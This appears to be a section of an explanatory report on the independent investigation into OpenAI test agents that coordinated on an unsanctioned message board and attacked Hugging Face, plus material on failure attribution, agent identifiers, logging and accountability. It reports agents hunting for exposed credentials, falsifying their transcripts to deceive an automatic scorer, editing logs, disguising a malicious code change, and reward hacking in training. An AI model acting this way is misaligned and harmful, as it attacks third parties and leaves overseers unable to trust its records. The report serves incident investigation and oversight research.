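On 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, OpenAI published its technical report and three outside researchers published theirs. Two of the three work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

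The investigators relied on two records. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. That count greatly overstated the number of messages, because agents had cut many files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece separately. After reassembling the files, the investigators had just over 70,000 messages and files.

The second record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found 1,196 of them by searching for the board's address and the characters that agents put at the start of their messages. That number fits the estimate of 1,200 participants. The names on the messages were unreliable because agents chose their own. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned that it was an agent's name only on their last visit to OpenAI.

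The estimate of 700 attackers comes from an AI model that read all the transcripts and flagged any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching for the company's exposed credentials. The number therefore depends on this definition as well as the model's accuracy. Counting only agents that sent commands to Hugging Face's systems would probably give a lower number.

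The investigators also tested whether they had enough transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI analysts look for the action that produced each one. The analysts found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent that probably wrote the message for another six. The 93% reconstruction rate has a plausible range of about 86% to 97%. It measures only whether the records show who wrote a message, which is much easier to establish than why the agent wrote it.

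An earlier version of this test showed that the transcripts were seriously incomplete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to those transcripts, and a larger check by OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30%. OpenAI then supplied the larger set, in which the investigators found that agents had falsified some of their records. Without the message board, the investigators would have had no good way to estimate how much was missing.

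### What stayed uncertain

Wijk and colleagues believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early or had gaps, and agents also exchanged information elsewhere, including on outside services.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. These tests mostly covered stretches with many known times, so other parts of the timeline may be less accurate. An error of a few minutes could change which of two agents appears to have discovered something first.

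The agents had also worked on falsifying the transcripts, wrongly assuming that the test's automatic scorer would read them to check for cheating. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made a command or its result look different from what it was. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. A perfect forgery would leave no trace, but the investigators argue that if there had been any, they would expect to see some half-successful attempts too, and they saw none.

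The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the surrounding system that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. The investigators found attempts to change messages but none that succeeded. Nightly digests held by an outsider, as suggested earlier for hash chains, would have shown whether the older entries had been changed or deleted.

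GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check in six days at OpenAI. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but couldn't rule it out. A model that checks transcripts of its own behaviour may share the blind spots that caused that behaviour, and Ghanem's ratio measures this kind of correlated failure.

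### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Most failures of AI agents are much less dramatic than an attack on another company. Researchers have tried to find their causes systematically, which they call failure attribution. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, human annotators identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Researchers can then test automatic methods against these answers.

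Naming the right step is much harder than naming the right agent. In 58 of the runs, the team had five agents and a typical run lasted about 33 steps, so a random guess would name the right agent about 20% of the time but the right step only about 3%. A method's two scores should be judged separately, because a poor score for agents could be quite good for steps.

Even a perfect score would show only that the method agrees with the annotators. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, re-examined 88 of these runs and looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 37 (42%), that fault came before the step the annotators had called decisive. Both answers can be right, since a team may make a mistake early and still be able to recover later.

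In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Someone who read only the end of the transcript would just see an agent waiting. The first error was renaming the account, but the agent might still have completed the task if it had then sent the message to the right person.

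Across 95 failed runs, the first mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model made these judgements, so people need to check them.

A simple text search showed that in 26 of the 58 runs with five-agent teams, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators usually blamed an agent other than the coordinator for these failures. That agent may well have made a serious mistake earlier, but a method that must always name an agent cannot record that the surrounding program produced the answer.

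### Why a full transcript may not show the cause

A transcript can show that an agent read a message and then joined the attack, but not whether it would have joined anyway. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the agent without the message (level L2 in the scheme from the first section). The outside investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. Even with the model, they would have had to simulate hundreds of other agents whose messages depended on one another.

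The cause may also lie in the model's training. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind these agents. In one case an agent copied a hidden answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. None of this would appear in a transcript from July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The August investigation did not cover training.

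OpenAI attributes the incidents to a combination of impossible test tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew in other agents. It found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is decent evidence that the test conditions mattered, but OpenAI made the measurement itself, and the result does not show what prompted any particular agent.

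The agents' transcripts also leave out people's decisions. The attack might not have happened if staff had stopped the tests after the alert on 27 June, but no transcript would record why they didn't. To find out, an investigator needs the incident tickets and interviews with the people involved. OpenAI's response was also outside the scope of the August investigation.

### Agent identifiers and activity logs

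An agent identifier is a code attached to everything an agent does. It could identify the organisation running the agent, the model version, and the person or agent that assigned the task. An activity log would record each action under that code, with the time and the result. If the requests to Hugging Face had carried a code registered to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it found the intrusion.

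Before 6 July, many of OpenAI's test runs shared one login for an internal server, so the login alone could not show which agent had done what. Separate identifiers would have fixed this. They would be less reliable outside the company, because an agent that breaks the rules may also remove its identifier or send its requests through somebody else's service. The operator's network should therefore add the identifier where the agent can't change it. A website could refuse requests without an identifier, but then it would also need a way to recognise human visitors.

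The log should also be kept where the agent cannot edit it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often edited logs they could find in their own environment. The edits did not affect the transcripts the investigators used, because OpenAI recorded those separately.

Privacy is the main objection to these proposals. The log of an agent that books medical appointments or answers email contains details of its user's private life, and a permanent identifier would let websites link that user's visits. It would help to give the agent a different identifier on each website and let only the operator connect them. But websites would then depend on the operator to investigate, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise the work of its own agents.

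Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest a compromise in which companies that use AI in their own research would track what their agents have permission to do and how often AI systems subvert the company's controls. They could share sensitive figures only with selected auditors or officials. The paper also points out that companies can monitor agents continuously, which people would not accept for themselves at work. This distinction holds when an agent works alone, but a log of its conversation with an employee also monitors the employee.

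Logs can also expose secrets such as credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted. It switched to a model running on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The cost of reading logs may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of storing them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits, provided free by OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also said it could not reconstruct exact times for every action with the time and computing power available. A benefits agency could not spend that much on each complaint, but its agents would produce much shorter transcripts. The agency could also keep full records only of consequential actions, such as payments, messages to outsiders and changes to a person's file.

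### Who has to answer for the agents

An identifier can lead an investigator to a company, but it does not show who within the company is responsible. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that whoever directs AI research and accepts its results be accountable for all of it, even if hundreds of agents took part. Independent auditors would ask these people to explain the work without help from AI, and the work would stop if they could not.

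The rule would suit the benefits agency, where a manager chose to use the agents and a caseworker confirmed the refusal. It is harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody at OpenAI asked for it or accepted its results. The obvious candidates to hold accountable are the people who directed the tests and those who let the tests continue after the alerts. An audit in early July might have found that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board.

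Legal responsibility is also unsettled. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), however, asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US law against computer hacking.

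In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of its conduct but had considerable control over who could question it. It agreed on the seven questions with the outside investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. The investigators accepted no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they say they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

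A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, called for investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter wanted lawmakers to consider requiring this access for serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Investigators with that power could have asked for the training records and the incident tickets from June without first agreeing on the questions with OpenAI.
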